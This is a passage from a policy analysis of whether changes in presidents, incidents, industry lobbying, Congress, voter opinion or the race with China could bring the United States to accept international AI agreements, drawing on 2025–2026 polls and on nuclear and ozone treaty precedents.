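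Domestic rules could still lead to international ones. Newton observes that laboratories can avoid data-centre bans by moving to other states or countries, and the Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia. If Congress made American developers test their models and report incidents, the companies and their senators would have a reason to demand the same of foreign competitors, much as American CFC producers did.

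### What voters say about international agreements

In an AP-NORC survey from September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it highly important that the government keep it under human control (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times.

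Support for working with other countries depends heavily on the question asked. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 51 per cent said the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49 per cent said it should act independently, a gap within the three-point margin of error (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone.

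The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found much more support for a specific treaty. In its survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, 74 per cent, including 75 per cent of Republicans, wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with a UN agency monitoring and enforcing the ban. The respondents came from opt-in online panels and, unlike most voters, had read a briefing and arguments on both sides. The result suggests that mentioning the UN does not by itself put Republicans off, at least when they dislike the weapon and have not yet heard Trump attack the treaty.

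Other surveys fall between these two. In research by Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, only 19 per cent of Republicans wanted the United States to develop AI independently of its allies, but this is weak evidence of support for an agreement with China. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that respondents thought American dominance in AI very important but still preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict regulation, found that international scientific organisations were among adults' top choices to decide how advanced AI develops.

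Voters are more divided over China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the American lead. Many people seem to want both safety rules and competition with China. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of adults would make developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 69 per cent in the same poll thought it important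 to keep competing with China.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous agents doing it, and 52 per cent chose humans while 33 per cent chose agents. A president could probably find more support for an agreement on misuse by terrorists and criminals than for one on loss of control. Misuse is also the subject on which the United States has been most willing to accept binding UN rules.

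Voters' concern has so far had little effect on foreign policy. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC survey, and he rejected UN governance the same month. Support for a treaty could also fall once opponents campaigned against it. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 74 per cent of respondents and 66 per cent of Democrats did not trust China's Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Senators who wanted to reject a treaty with China could easily appeal to that distrust.

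### A smaller lead over China

Trump has explained his reluctance to open American AI to China by saying that the country in the lead does not do that. This suggests that he or a successor might be more willing to accept limits if the United States lost its lead.

The nuclear record partly supports the view that the United States will accept limits once it no longer expects to keep its lead. It agreed to freeze its missile launchers in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers and neither country expected to regain a safe advantage. But it made its most ambitious proposal for limits, the Baruch Plan, while it still had a monopoly on the bomb.

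AI offers a less hopeful example. Six months after DeepSeek's release narrowed the apparent gap, the administration published an AI Action Plan entitled "Winning the Race". Public opinion might also push towards competition. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten (RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). That does not mean they would accept every risk to keep it. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

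A shrinking lead would probably make Washington speed up at first. It would make an agreement more likely only if both governments came to believe that neither could win, which is hard to be sure of while models improve every few months.

### The conditions in order of evidence

The table ranks the six conditions by the strength of the evidence that each could change American policy towards the UN. The order is a judgement and does not indicate how soon each might happen.

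| Condition | Evidence | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A different president | Good: American policy changed after January 2025 | Candidates for 2028 say which AI agreements they would sign |
| A serious incident | Good that shocks change policy, mixed on whether they lead to the UN | Washington warns a foreign victim within days and asks an international body to act |
| Pressure from companies | One strong precedent, the Montreal Protocol | Developers lobby for a specific international text, and their political funds stop opposing its supporters |
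| Congress | Fair for domestic rules, weak for international ones | A law requires incident reports and lets a federal office share them abroad |
| Voters | Strong on concern about AI, weak on its effect on foreign policy | Most Republicans favour coordination in a poll like Fox's |
| A smaller lead over China | Contradictory | American officials offer China equal limits instead of tighter chip controls |

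The United States will have a new president by January 2029, but that president may not favor the UN. Several of these conditions would probably have to coincide, as they did for the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when American producers wanted common rules, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer and President Reagan was willing to sign.

Governments that want American participation could prepare a short draft agreement on incident warnings before the next serious AI accident, because Washington may be willing to discuss one for only a few months afterwards. Kennedy could sign a test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis because diplomats had already spent years on drafts.
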